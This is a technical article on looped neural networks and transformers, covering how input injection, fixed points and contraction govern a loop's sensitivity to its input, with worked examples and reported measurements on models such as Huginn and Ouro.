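A nonlinear loop can lose almost all information about its input while its Lipschitz constant grows without limit. The update $f(y) = (3y - y^3)/2$, for $y$ between −1 and 1, has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1. Starting from 0.1, the state moves through 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85 and 0.97 as it approaches 1. All positive inputs converge to 1 and all negative inputs to −1, so eventually only the input's sign matters. At an input of 0.1, the sensitivity rises to 4.8 after five steps and falls to 0.001 after nine. At 0, the slope is 1.5 at every step, so the sensitivity after $t$ steps is $1.5^t$, or 58 after ten. Estimating the Lipschitz constant from gradients at random inputs would give a value near zero after enough steps, because the steep region around 0 keeps getting narrower.

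### Why these loops lose their input

Labovich proves that this is typical of loops without injection. The proof starts with the number of fixed points. In one dimension, a fixed point is where the graph of $f$ meets the diagonal line $f(y) = y$. Unless the slope there is exactly 1, the graph crosses the diagonal, and no other fixed point lies right next to it. The update $f(y) = y$ is an exception because every state is fixed, but changing it to $0.99y$ makes zero the only fixed point.

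In higher dimensions, the condition is that no eigenvalue of the Jacobian equals 1. Labovich shows that this holds at every fixed point for almost all parameter settings, so the fixed points are isolated and countable. If the states stay within a bounded region, there are finitely many fixed points. The input can then only select one of them. The proof assumes that small changes to the state and the parameters together can move $f(y) - y$ in any direction. Labovich verifies this assumption for simple linear networks but not for transformers.

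What happens near a fixed point depends on the spectral radius of its Jacobian:

- Below 1, the fixed point attracts nearby states. The sensitivity to the input is a product of Jacobians, one per step, and the later ones all resemble the Jacobian at the fixed point. The product therefore shrinks exponentially.
- Above 1, at least one direction repels. Almost every nearby state eventually moves away, so iteration practically never reaches the point.
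- At exactly 1, convergence can be very slow. The update $y - y^3$, for example, takes about 5,000 steps to get from 0.5 to 0.01.

A limited set of fixed points could still be enough for sudoku, since a network could in principle have one for each of the about $6.7 \times 10^{21}$ completed grids. But training would have to make each puzzle start in the region that leads to its own solution, and Labovich argues that vanishing gradients make this hard to learn.

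To test the theory, Labovich trained single-layer transformers of about a million parameters with up to 30 iterations, then ran them for 500 iterations. The hard chess puzzles had ratings of 1,600 to 2,000, above any in training. The hard sudoku puzzles were the 20% that required the most backtracking from a standard solver. The hard prefix-sum problems were those with 512-bit strings. The table gives the percentage of completely correct answers for the best configuration of each kind, averaged over ten runs.

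| Task | Easy, no injection | Easy, with injection | Hard, no injection | Hard, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 43.9 | 78.3 | 17.2 | 41.3 |
| Sudoku | 37.5 | 57.8 | 8.5 | 34.7 |
| Prefix sums | 95.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Labovich attributes the complete failure on 512-bit prefix sums without injection to the fixed points' dependence on the size of the state. That size grows with the string, whereas chess and sudoku boards stay the same size. On this account, what a network learned about reaching the fixed points at one string length does not help at another.

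Injection adds about 0.13 million parameters, but the added size probably doesn't explain the gap, because ordinary 15-layer transformers with more than ten times as many parameters solved at most 0.2% of the hard sudoku puzzles. Injection alone wasn't enough. Some configurations that fed the input only into the attention and feedforward layers, without normalising the loop's output, scored at most 0.1% on the 512-bit strings.

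### How sensitivity accumulates with injection

Now suppose the network receives $x$ at every step, so that $y_{t+1} = G(y_t, x)$, and starts from the same $y_0$ for every input. Let $\mu$ be a contraction factor that works for every input, and let $L_x$ be the largest factor by which one update can magnify a change in $x$ with $y_t$ held fixed.

Compare the runs for two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, with states $y_t$ and $y'_t$. The next states differ because the incoming states differ and because the inputs differ. Changing one at a time gives

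$$\|y_{t+1} - y'_{t+1}\| \le \|G(y_t, x) - G(y'_t, x)\| + \|G(y'_t, x) - G(y'_t, x')\| \le \mu\|y_t - y'_t\| + L_x\|x - x'\|$$

If $L_t$ is the Lipschitz constant of the $t$-step map, it follows that

$$L_{t+1} \le \mu L_t + L_x, \qquad L_0 = 0$$

Applying this repeatedly gives $L_x(1 + \mu + \mu^2 + \dots + \mu^{t-1})$, which adds up to

$$L_t \le L_x\,\frac{1 - \mu^t}{1 - \mu}$$

With $L_x = 1$ and $\mu = 0.9$, the bound is 1 after one step, 1.9 after two, 6.5 after ten, and 10 in the limit. The update $0.9y + x$ reaches this bound. Each step adds the change in $x$ to the output, and 90% of that contribution remains after the next step, 81% after the one following, and so on.

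| Contraction factor | Limit of the bound, for $L_x = 1$ | Steps to reach 90% of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 230 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,302 |

If $\mu$ is 1, the sum grows by $L_x$ at every step and has no limit. If $\mu$ is 1.1, the sum reaches about $16L_x$ after ten steps and $1{,}164L_x$ after 50.

Repeated application can also lower sensitivity, since the bound is only an upper limit. The update $-0.9y + x$ also has a contraction factor of 0.9, but each effect of the input partly cancels the one before. The sensitivity goes from 1 to 0.1, then 0.91, then 0.18, and eventually settles at about 0.53. Sensitivity can also stay low when contraction is slow. The update $0.99y + 0.01x$ needs 230 steps to get 90% of the way to its fixed point, but that fixed point is $x$ itself, so the sensitivity never exceeds 1. The bound, $L_x/(1-\mu) = 0.01/0.01$,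 is also 1.

A looped transformer's design determines how much of the old state it keeps. Transformer layers normally have skip connections, which pass the old state through unchanged. In the simplified linear analysis of *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, a loop without injection therefore multiplies the old state by exactly 1, the boundary between shrinking and growing. The usual starting weights for an injection layer tend to bring this factor below 1.

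The state a loop carries over can also contain a copy of the input. With the update $0.9y + x$, the fixed point is $10x$, of which $9x$ comes from the old state and only $x$ from the new injection. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* notes that this carry-over can amplify or cancel the input, which can hurt performance. It proposes orthogonal injection, which removes the old state's component along the injected vector before adding that vector. The state entering the transformer layers on each pass then has exactly the injected vector as its component in that direction. The rest of the state can still respond strongly to the input.

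### The sensitivity of the fixed point

When the loop has settled, there is an exact formula. Let $J_y$ and $J_x$ be the Jacobians of one update at the fixed point, with respect to the state and the input. The fixed point satisfies $y^* = G(y^*, x)$ for every $x$, so both sides must change at the same rate:

$$\frac{dy^*}{dx} = J_y\frac{dy^*}{dx} + J_x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dy^*}{dx} = (I - J_y)^{-1}J_x$$

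Here $I$ is the identity matrix. For $0.9y + x$, the formula gives $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$, and for $-0.9y + x$ it gives $1/1.9 \approx 0.53$. When the spectral radius of $J_y$ is below 1, the inverse equals $I + J_y + J_y^2 + \dots$. This is the same kind of sum as before, except that it includes directions and signs. Without injection, $J_x$ is zero, so the result is also zero.

Labovich proves that the sensitivity of the $t$-step map approaches the fixed-point formula if the iteration converges to a fixed point where $J_y$ has a spectral radius below 1. This needs proof because functions can converge while their slopes don't. For example, $\sin(t^2x)/t$ approaches zero as $t$ grows, but its slope at $x = 0$ is $t$. Under Labovich's conditions, late steps have nearly the same Jacobians as the fixed point, and the effects of early steps have shrunk toward zero, so the accumulated sensitivity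 approaches the sum above.

The eigenvalues of $J_y$ can be a misleading guide to the size of that sum. Use the earlier matrix as $J_y$:

$$J_y = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - J_y)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 40 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the input adds directly to the state, so that $J_x = I$, the gain is about 40, even though both eigenvalues are 0.5, which would suggest a gain of 2. Raising the second input by 1 eventually raises the second coordinate by 2. The first coordinate then receives an extra $10 \times 2 = 20$ at every step, and its own feedback doubles that to 40.

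One step of this update can stretch a vector by a factor of 10, so the update is not a contraction in the Euclidean norm. Rescaling the second coordinate of the state by 40 makes the update a contraction with a factor of 0.64. But a change of 1 in the second input then moves the rescaled state by 40 in a single step, so $L_x$ rises from 1 to 40. The rescaling therefore moves the amplification from the contraction factor to $L_x$ within the bound.

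Buehlmaier found the same gap between eigenvalues and norms in small looped transformers. Each iteration of these networks multiplies the old state by a fixed fraction, called the carry, and adds the output of a transformer block. Buehlmaier tested ten sets of random weights at each of five carry values. The table gives averages for a low and a high carry, using only the networks that settled.

| Carry | Spectral radius | Largest one-step stretch | Networks that did not settle |
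|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 1.88 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.974 | 1.07 | 2 of 10 |

In every network that settled, small disturbances eventually died out, but a single step could magnify some of them. The bound with $\mu$ therefore gives no finite limit for these networks in the Euclidean norm, but the formula for the fixed point still applies. The states of the other networks stayed bounded but were still changing after 20,000 iterations, with no fixed point to which the formula could apply.

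As the carry rose from 0.3 to 0.95, the gap between the spectral radius and 1 shrank from 0.159 to 0.012, so the loops settled more slowly. This probably didn't make them much more sensitive to their inputs. Buehlmaier's networks add the input to the state before the block reads it, so the block responds equally to a change in either. In one network, that response shrank from 1.63 to 0.12 between the same two carry values. As with $0.99y + 0.01x$, a high carry slows the loop but also weakens the input's effect on each step. Buehlmaier's figures are for changes in the state, so the conclusion about inputs is an inference.

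Labovich measured the spectral radius of trained sudoku networks with injection, using five puzzles for each of 16 configurations. Where the iteration converged, the average spectral radius was between 0.89 and 0.97. The iteration never converged in four configurations, and in most of the others it failed to converge on at least one puzzle. The formula therefore describes only some of these networks' behavior.

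### The reciprocal, step by step

The update from Liu and colleagues that computes $1/x$ without dividing shows all of this in a case with exact answers. With a step size $\eta$ between 0 and 1, it is

$$G(y, x) = y - \eta\,(xy - 1), \qquad 0 < x \le 1$$

Subtracting $1/x$ from both sides shows that each update multiplies the distance to $1/x$ by $1 - \eta x$. Starting from $y_0 = 0$, the state after $t$ updates is therefore

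$$y_t = \frac{1 - (1 - \eta x)^t}{x}$$

Write $s_t$ for the slope of $y_t$ as a function of $x$. Differentiating the update gives

$$s_{t+1} = (1 - \eta x)\,s_t - \eta\,y_t$$

For $\eta = 0.5$ and $x = 0.1$, the first three states are 0.5, 0.975 and 1.426. The first slope is 0, because $y_0 = 0$ makes the first update independent of $x$. The second is $-0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.25$, and the third is $0.95 \times (-0.25) - 0.5 \times 0.975 = -0.725$. Continuing in this way gives:

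| Updates | State at $x = 0.1$ | Size of slope at $x = 0.1$ | Size of slope as $x$ approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.975 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 4.01 | 8.6 | 11.25 |
| 50 | 9.23 | 72.1 | 306 |
| 100 | 9.94 | 96.3 | 1,237.5 |
| Limit | 10 | 100 | none |

The formula for the fixed point also gives the limit of 100. At $x = 0.1$, $J_y$ is 0.95 and $J_x$ is $-0.5 \times 10 = -5$, so the slope is $J_x/(1 - J_y) = -5/0.05 = -100$. For any $x$, the step size cancels and leaves $-1/x^2$, the slope of the reciprocal. A smaller step size therefore slows the iteration but does not reduce the sensitivity of the fixed point.

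The sensitivity takes longer to settle than the state. After 50 updates, the state is within 8% of its limit, but the sensitivity is still 28% below its own. Stopping the loop when the state has nearly settled would therefore underestimate the sensitivity of the fixed point.

The last column of the table comes from letting $x$ approach 0. The contraction factor then approaches 1, and $y_t$ approaches $\eta t$. Each update adds $\eta$ times the current state to the size of the slope, so the total is

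$$\eta^2\,(0 + 1 + 2 + \dots + (t-1)) = \frac{\eta^2\,t(t-1)}{2}$$

The slope is steeper the closer $x$ is to 0, so this is also the Lipschitz constant of the $t$-step map over all inputs between 0 and 1. It is finite for every $t$ but grows without limit as $t$ increases. If $x$ is at least 0.1, the constant never exceeds 100. The general bound with $\mu = 0.95$ and $L_x = 5$ also has a limit of 100. After ten steps, that bound is 40 but the true slope at $x = 0.1$ is 8.6, because $L_x = 5$ corresponds to a state of 10, which the iteration has not yet reached.

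Getting 90% of the way to the answer takes 45 updates at $x = 0.1$, 460 at 0.01 and about 4,600 at 0.001. Liu and colleagues point out that an ordinary network without a loop needs more layers or units as inputs approach zero. The looped update repeats the same few operations for longer.

### Which functions a gentle update can compute

Liu and colleagues ask which target maps are the fixed points of an update as well behaved as this one. They call an update regular if it meets two conditions:

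- For any given state $y$, the update has a finite Lipschitz constant in $x$ over the whole domain. This constant may grow with the size of $y$, but at most linearly.
- For any given input $x$, the update is a contraction in $y$. The factor $\mu(x)$ may vary with the input, as long as it is below 1 and changes continuously.

The reciprocal update satisfies the definition. Its Lipschitz constant in $x$ is $\eta|y|$, and its contraction factor is $1 - \eta x$. This factor gets arbitrarily close to 1 as $x$ approaches 0, which the definition allows.

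Two theorems together show that regular updates can compute exactly the locally Lipschitz maps. Every locally Lipschitz target map $F$ is the fixed point of some regular update, and conversely, the fixed point of any regular update is a locally Lipschitz function of the input. The computable maps therefore include some that have no global Lipschitz constant, such as $1/x$.

To prove that an update exists for every target, they construct one that moves the state part of the way towards the right answer:

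$$G(y, x) = y + \varepsilon(x)\,(F(x) - y)$$

The update $y \mapsto y - \varepsilon(x)(y - F(x))$ has fixed point $F(x)$ and contraction factor $1 - \varepsilon(x)$. If the step size $\varepsilon$ were constant, the term $\varepsilon F(x)$ would be unbounded for a target such as $F(x) = 1/x$. The step size therefore has to shrink where the target is steep or large, so that $\varepsilon(x)$ and $\varepsilon(x)F(x)$ both have finite Lipschitz constants. For the reciprocal, $\varepsilon(x) = \eta x$ works because $\varepsilon(x)F(x)$ is then the constant $\eta$. The update becomes $y \mapsto y - \eta(xy - 1)$.

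A general target needs a recipe for the step size. On a bounded domain, let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest point where $F$ stops being locally Lipschitz, such as 0 for the reciprocal. Let $h_1(r)$ be the steepest ratio of output change to input change among inputs at least that far away, and let $h_2(r)$ be the largest output there. The proof uses

$$\hat\varepsilon(r) = \int_0^r \frac{ds}{1 + h_1(s) + h_2(s)}, \qquad \varepsilon(x) = \frac{\hat\varepsilon(r)}{1 + \hat\varepsilon(r)}$$

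As $x$ approaches a point where $F$ blows up, $h_1$ or $h_2$ grows, and the step size shrinks fast enough to offset both the steepness and the size of $F$. For unbounded domains, Liu and colleagues cover the space with overlapping cubes and blend the step sizes from each cube.

The recipe guarantees a regular update, but that update can be slow. For the reciprocal, $h_1(s) = 1/s^2$ and $h_2(s) = 1/s$, so the step size near 0 is about $x^3/3$. At $x = 0.1$ the step size is 0.0003, compared with 0.05 for the simple update, so getting 90% of the way to the answer would take about 7,500 steps instead of 45.

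The proof of the converse uses the recursion for $L_t$. Because $\mu(x)$ is continuous, every input has a neighbourhood in which $\mu(x)$ stays below some $\bar\mu < 1$. The contraction keeps the states there within a bounded region, so a single $L_x$ covers all of them. The $t$-step map then has a constant of at most $L_x/(1 - \bar\mu)$ in that neighbourhood for every $t$, so the fixed point also has a finite local constant. If the states stay bounded, the fixed point can become infinitely steep only where the contraction factor approaches 1, which is also where the iteration becomes infinitely slow.

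### How much the theorems explain

The update in the existence proof contains the target $F$, so writing it down requires already knowing $F$. The difficult part cancels for the reciprocal, but in general $\varepsilon(x)F(x)$ can be about as complicated as $F(x)$. For example, a zigzag with a billion turns and slopes of 1 and −1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it is already simple by the theorem's measure. Multiplying it by a slowly varying step size wouldn't make the turns any easier for a network to represent.

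The contrast between simple updates and complex targets also depends on the domain. On a compact domain, one that is bounded and includes its boundary, every locally Lipschitz map is globally Lipschitz, a standard fact that Liu and colleagues prove as a lemma. If the ratio of output change to input change had no upper limit, pairs of inputs with ever larger ratios would have to lie ever closer together, because the outputs are bounded. Some of these pairs would then converge to a point in the domain, which contradicts the map having a finite Lipschitz constant near that point.

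For example, $F(x) = 1/x$ on the interval from 0.001 to 1 has a Lipschitz constant of a million. Because this is finite, the theorem's definition treats the target $F$ as being as simple as the update. Taking smaller steps toward the target can make an update as insensitive to $x$ as one likes. With a constant step size $\varepsilon$ of one millionth, the update $y + \varepsilon(F(x) - y)$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in $x$ and gets 90% of the way to $F(x)$ in about 2.3 million steps. The update $y - 0.5(xy - 1)$ gets that far in at most about 4,600 steps. Both updates are regular, and the theorems do not distinguish between them, although only the second is a useful method.

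The theorems are more informative when the domain leaves out points where the target breaks down. A simple optimisation problem is to choose $y$ between −1 and 1 so that $xy$ is as large as possible. The solution is 1 for positive $x$ and −1 for negative $x$, and any $y$ is equally good at $x = 0$. Away from 0, the solution is locally constant, but it has no global Lipschitz constant, since inputs of −0.01 and 0.01 give a ratio of 100 and closer pairs give more. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the regular update

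$$G(y, x) = y + \tfrac12\,(x - |x|\,y)$$

has the correct solution as its fixed point for every $x$ other than 0. Starting from $y_0 = 0$, its $t$-step map has a Lipschitz constant of $t/2$, so repetition gradually turns a gentle slope into a jump. Liu and colleagues treat linear programs, the general version of this problem, in the same way. They leave out the problems whose solution isn't unique or continuous, and prove that the solution is locally Lipschitz on the rest.

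Any real computation also stops after a finite number of steps. The reciprocal update raises the state by at most 0.5 per step, so the state can't exceed 50 after 100 steps. At $x = 0.001$ it has reached only 48.8, while the correct value is 1,000. With a fixed number of steps, a regular update is least accurate where the target is steepest. A faster root-finding method can help, but it may require the same steep operation that the update is meant to approximate. For example, Newton's method would solve $xy - 1 = 0$ in one step, but that step divides by $x$.

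Finally, the theorems don't establish whether training finds a suitable update. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied this question on a different kind of problem, training looped transformers to compute running products in groups, such as the combined effect of a series of shuffles of four objects. Known methods can solve that task in a fixed number of steps, or in a number that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. The trained networks instead worked along the sequence at a steady rate, close to the minimum that training required. They solved one position per iteration when they had as many iterations as positions, and two when they had half as many.

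On shuffles of five objects, networks failed when trained jointly on the whole task but succeeded when they learned the basic operation first. Training can therefore miss a suitable update even when one exists. These tasks have discrete inputs, so the results don't test the theorems directly.

Trained loops can also become less accurate with more steps. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of correct positions in sequences of 32 shuffles of four objects. For one group of networks, this share rose from 38% after 4 iterations to 97% after 16, then fell to 78% after 48. On another task, the share fell from 75% after 8 iterations to 5% after 48. A regular update whose fixed point is the right answer brings the state closer to that answer at every step, so these networks had not learned such an update. In the trained models that Liu and colleagues measured, by contrast, errors fell and then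 levelled off as sensitivity grew.

A stable fixed point can be the wrong answer. Buehlmaier trained a looped transformer to copy a symbol from the start of a sequence to the end, rewarding only the output after eight iterations. The model answered correctly only when it ran for close to eight iterations, and its output became wrong as it converged to the fixed point. Training had nevertheless made the fixed point more stable. On two test inputs, the spectral radius there was about 0.72, compared with 0.84 before training.

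## Measuring sensitivity iteration by iteration in trained networks

A formula gives the sensitivity of the reciprocal update after any number of iterations. Trained networks have no such formula, so researchers run the network on pairs of similar inputs and compare the outputs after each iteration. This gives one empirical Lipschitz constant per iteration, written $L_t$.

### The protocol

1. Choose the pairs of inputs once and use the same pairs at every iteration. Otherwise, a change in $L_t$ could come from the new pairs.
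2. Start both runs of a pair from the same state. If the network starts from random noise, both runs need the same random draw.
3. Apply the update to each input, recording the output after every application.
4. For each $t$, divide the distance between the two outputs by the distance between the two inputs. The largest ratio is $L_t$. Note which pair produced it.
5. Plot $L_t$ beside the error against the correct answers and the distance between successive states.
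6. Report how many iterations the network ran in training as well as in the test, as Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, recommend for studies that run a network for longer than its training did.

The table below shows the procedure for one pair of inputs, 0.1 and 0.11, using the reciprocal update $y - 0.5(xy - 1)$ starting from zero. The last two columns are for the input 0.1.

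| Updates | State for 0.1 | State for 0.11 | Ratio | Length of last step | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 10 | 4.013 | 3.928 | 8.5 | 0.32 | 60% |
| 50 | 9.231 | 8.554 | 67.7 | 0.040 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 9.941 | 9.059 | 88.2 | 0.003 | 0.6% |

The ratio rises while the steps and the error shrink, so the iteration is converging to a steep function. A rising ratio alone would not be enough to conclude this, because the ratio can also rise when the state does not converge. For the update $1.1y + x$, the ratio reaches 1,164 after 50 updates, but the 50th step is 107 times as long as the first.

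If one update consists of several layers, the successive states have to come from the same layer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* reports that each layer in a loop tends to settle at its own fixed point. States from different layers can therefore stay far apart even after the loop has converged.

$L_t$ can also rise simply because the output grows. For example, the update $0.9y + 0.1x$ converges to $x$, a very simple target. Starting from zero, its $L_t$ still rises from 0.1 to 1, because the first output is only a tenth of its final size. Plotting the size of the output alongside $L_t$ would reveal this.

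Each $L_t$ is also only a lower bound on the constant of the $t$-step map. If $L_1$ is 0.1 and $L_{100}$ is 5, the constant after 100 updates is at least 5, but the constant after one update might also be 5 if the test pairs missed the place where the map is steepest. An upper bound below 5 on the one-step constant would rule this out, and upper bounds are much easier to compute for one step than for 100.

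Automatic differentiation can replace the pairs. In forward mode, it carries a derivative along with the state, so a single run gives the sensitivity to one direction of change at every iteration. But the steepest direction can differ between iterations, so finding the worst case requires a separate search for each $t$.

### Errors from the solver

Implicit models often use a root-finding solver that stops when the state is close enough to the fixed point, and the remaining error affects the measured ratio. If each output is off by 0.001 and the inputs differ by 0.001, the errors can change the distance between the outputs by up to 0.002, and therefore the ratio by up to 2. If the inputs are 0.1 apart, the same errors change the ratio by at most 0.02.

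The error can be much larger than the solver's stopping threshold. Solvers usually stop when another update would barely move the state. If the contraction factor is $\mu$ and the next update would move the state by $r$, the state can be as far as $r/(1-\mu)$ from the fixed point. For the reciprocal at $x = 0.1$, $\mu$ is 0.95, so a state that would move by 0.001 is still 0.02 away. If two inputs were 0.001 apart and their outputs were off by that much in opposite directions, the ratio would be wrong by 40.

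In practice the two errors often have the same direction and partly cancel, as they do for the reciprocal. They cancel less well if the solver takes a different number of steps for each input. If the states are still moving by 0.001 per step, one extra step for one input can change the ratio by 1.

Running a fixed number of plain updates on both inputs avoids the problem, since the outputs then match those of the $t$-step map up to rounding. When measuring the fixed point itself, it helps to repeat the measurement with a threshold ten times smaller, because a noticeable change in the ratio means that solver error contributed to the first value.

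A random starting state has a similar effect. Suppose two runs start from states 1 apart, and each update shrinks that distance by 10%. After 32 updates, the states still differ by 0.034. If the inputs are 0.001 apart, this difference could add 34 to the ratio.

### Deblurring, fluid flow and linear programs

Liu and colleagues measured sensitivity iteration by iteration in four experiments on trained models, to test their theory that repeating a simple update can produce a complex function. In the three experiments with numerical outputs, they ran plain updates from a zero state for a fixed number of steps, so solver error does not affect their $L_t$.

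In the deblurring task, the input is a noisy photograph with motion blur, and the target is the sharp original. Each update adjusts the current estimate so that blurring it would reproduce the input more closely, then passes it through a denoising network. One design makes the adjustment with a single gradient step, and the other does so by solving a least-squares problem exactly.

The test used 200 photographs, cropped to 128 by 128 pixels. Liu and colleagues made five altered versions of each by adding a wave pattern to the sharp image and then blurring the result. The patterns, known as Fourier modes, ranged from broad waves to fine ripples. The blurred original and its altered versions contained the same noise, so the noise did not add to the distance between inputs.

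After one update, $L_t$ was 0.140 for the gradient design and 0.436 for the least-squares design. Over 100 updates, both values rose and levelled off near 5, while image accuracy improved and then stabilised. The least-squares design's final squared error was more than a third lower (a gain of over 2 decibels) than that of the same denoising network trained to deblur in one pass.

Waves suit this test because this kind of blur acts on each wave separately and weakens some much more than others. If the blur reduces a wave to a fifth of its strength, restoring it takes a factor of 5. But the five waves are only five directions in a space of at least 16,384 dimensions, and nobody searched for the worst one. The result therefore shows only that the 100-step map has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 5. Some of the growth from 0.140 may also come from scale, since the state starts at zero.

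**Fluid flow.** The steady Navier–Stokes equations relate the forces on a fluid to its motion when the flow doesn't change over time. The model takes the forces on a two-dimensional grid and predicts the vorticity, the local rate of spin. Solving the equations for a slightly different force takes a lot of computation, so Liu and colleagues instead added a small wave to the vorticity and calculated the change in force that would produce it, ignoring terms that are negligible for small waves.

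They did this with 15 waves for each of 500 test flows. The largest ratio rose from 23.1 after one update to about 367 after 50, while the average relative error fell to 0.078. The model had used 24 iterations in training, and it remained accurate at about twice that number.

The 15 waves for each flow include only 11 different ones, because some settings round to the same frequency. Liu and colleagues set each frequency as a percentage of 64, the highest frequency the grid can represent, and rounded it to a whole number. Both 1% and 2% round to 1, and three other pairs of settings also coincide. All 11 waves run diagonally across the grid.

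A linear program is the problem of minimizing a linear function, called the objective, subject to linear constraints. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 test problems, each with 50 variables and 10 constraints. In each problem they changed one component at a time: the coefficients of the constraints, the limits in those constraints, the coefficients of the objective, the lower bounds on the variables or the upper bounds. Each change had a random direction and a length of 0.0001.

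Over eight updates, two more than in training, $L_t$ rose for all five kinds of change and the average relative error fell to 0.146. Random directions probably underestimate the Lipschitz constant less here than they would for an image, because the inputs have fewer dimensions. On average, a random change to the 10 limits has a tenth of its squared length along the steepest direction, compared with a hundredth for a random change to the 100 nonzero coefficients.

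The five curves can't be ranked because they depend on units. For example, Liu and colleagues multiplied all costs by 0.01 when they generated the problems. This doesn't affect which solution is cheapest, but it makes any response to a change in costs 100 times as large per unit of change. The costs also need a separate check, since a small change in them usually doesn't change the best solution.

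In all three experiments, the altered inputs are plausible data rather than worst cases, so the results are relevant to ordinary use, but an attacker could probably find larger ratios. The error curves show that the outputs approach the correct answers, but this is less reassuring about $L_t$ than it seems, because outputs can be nearly right while their slopes are wrong. In the linear programs, a relative error of 0.146 means that a typical output is more than 1 away from the correct solution, over 10,000 times the length of the change in the input. An error that large would hide most mistakes in how the output responds to the change.

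### An edit-distance test on a language model

The fourth experiment used Huginn, a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping and colleagues released in 2025. It passes the prompt through two ordinary layers, applies a block of four layers repeatedly, and finishes with two more ordinary layers. The block starts from a random state and receives the embedded prompt at every iteration. In training, the number of iterations varied randomly around an average of 32.

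Liu and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of prompts that differ by one or two words but need very different answers. They had the model answer each prompt with a chosen number of iterations, then divided the edit distance between the two answers by the edit distance between the two prompts. The geometric mean of these ratios rose from about 29.2 with two iterations to about 52.5 with 16, where it levelled off.

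In one pair of prompts, the first was about the difference between "charge and voltage" and the second about the difference between "charge and pay". With two iterations, the model only repeated each prompt. With eight, it explained the first in terms of electricity and the second in terms of money.

This pair also shows that the ratio depends partly on the length of the answers. Turning "voltage" into "pay" takes six edits. When the model repeats the prompts, its answers also differ by six edits, so the ratio is 1. The average at that stage was already 29.2, so many other pairs must have produced very different texts. With 32 iterations, the two answers are about 125 and 175 characters long. Rewriting one as the other takes at most 175 edits, so the ratio can't exceed about 29. Longer answers could have had a higher ratio without differing more in meaning.

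The figure of 52.5 is an average of 200 ratios, not a Lipschitz constant, and it covers only pairs that Liu and colleagues chose because their answers should differ. The largest ratio must be at least 52.5, but the average isn't enough to determine how much higher it is.

The result would be easier to interpret with a control that used paraphrases, but the paper, including its appendices, has none. For example, "Explain the difference between charge and voltage" and "describe the difference between charge and voltage" should get much the same answer. If the ratio rose as much for such pairs as for pairs with different meanings, the model's wording would just be getting less stable. A rise only for pairs with different meanings would be good evidence that more iterations help the model distinguish between them. The paper also doesn't report whether the two prompts in a pair shared a random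 start.

Text generation also complicates the measurement, because each token depends on the ones the model has already produced. One different word near the start can change everything after it, even if the loop is no more sensitive than before. Comparing the model's scores for the first token of the answer would avoid this problem.

### Do looped language models settle?

Other groups have tracked the states of looped language models across iterations. Most measured whether the state settles or what happens after it is disturbed, rather than how it responds to a small change in the prompt.

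*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models, counting a token as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as long as its first ones. In the three models with input injection, including Huginn, 98% to 100% of tokens settled. Results varied widely among the models without injection. In the Ouro family, 93% to 96% of tokens settled in the 2.6-billion-parameter model, but only 10% to 19% in the 1.4-billion-parameter one.

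A longer test on the smaller Ouro model gave a similar result. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* ran four models for 128 iterations and measured how far each earlier state was from the last one. Huginn and two other models with injection converged quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. Drifting is only partly a defect in a loop without injection, because Labovich proved that such a loop forgets its input as it approaches an attracting fixed point.

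The error can rise even when the steps shrink. Olszowiec and colleagues ran the Ouro models for six iterations, two more than in training, and measured how often each iteration predicted the next token of the prompt correctly. The two base models were most accurate at the third or fourth iteration. On one set of mathematics problems, the smaller model's accuracy then fell from 0.605 to 0.580.

For Huginn, several measurements agree on when the loop has done most of its work:

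- Ha, Khuat and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Depth Truncation*, found that the length of an update, relative to the state, fell from 0.92 to 0.019 over 32 iterations. After the 16th, it was below 0.03, and stopping there barely changed the model's prediction loss.
- Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models*, measured the keys and values that the attention layers store at each iteration. The relative change from one iteration to the next fell from 0.54 to 0.014.
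- Olszowiec and colleagues found that 90% of the model's answer tokens had reached their final choice by iteration 8 to 11 of 16.

The edit-distance ratio that Liu and colleagues measured levelled off at about the same point, by iteration 16. Their curve therefore plausibly reflects the loop's convergence, but this doesn't show that the earlier rise came from a better grasp of meaning.

Lu and colleagues replaced Huginn's random initial state with one generated from the prompt's tokens. This makes each run repeatable, but it would not suit a test that compares pairs of prompts, because two prompts that differ by a word would start from different states.

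### Disturbing the state

Ha and colleagues also measured how a disturbance to the state grows or fades. Partway through the computation, they added random noise one-tenth the length of the state, then compared the disturbed run with the undisturbed one after each later step. Besides Huginn, they tested two ordinary transformers and Sona, a looped model with 543 million parameters that always ran for eight steps in training.

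| Model | Steps | Average factor per step |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 32 iterations | 0.892 |
| Sona | 8 block applications | 1.067 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 separate layers | 1.011 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 separate layers | 1.060 |

Only Huginn shrank the disturbance, multiplying it by 0.892 per iteration, which would leave about 2.6% after 32 iterations. Huginn's training varied the number of iterations, but an experiment on Sona suggests that this doesn't explain the shrinking. Ha and colleagues trained two copies of Sona for another 1,000 steps, one with a varying number of iterations and the other with a fixed number. The first copy multiplied the disturbance by 1.053 per iteration and the second by 1.069, so varying the number of iterations made little difference, at least over that much training.

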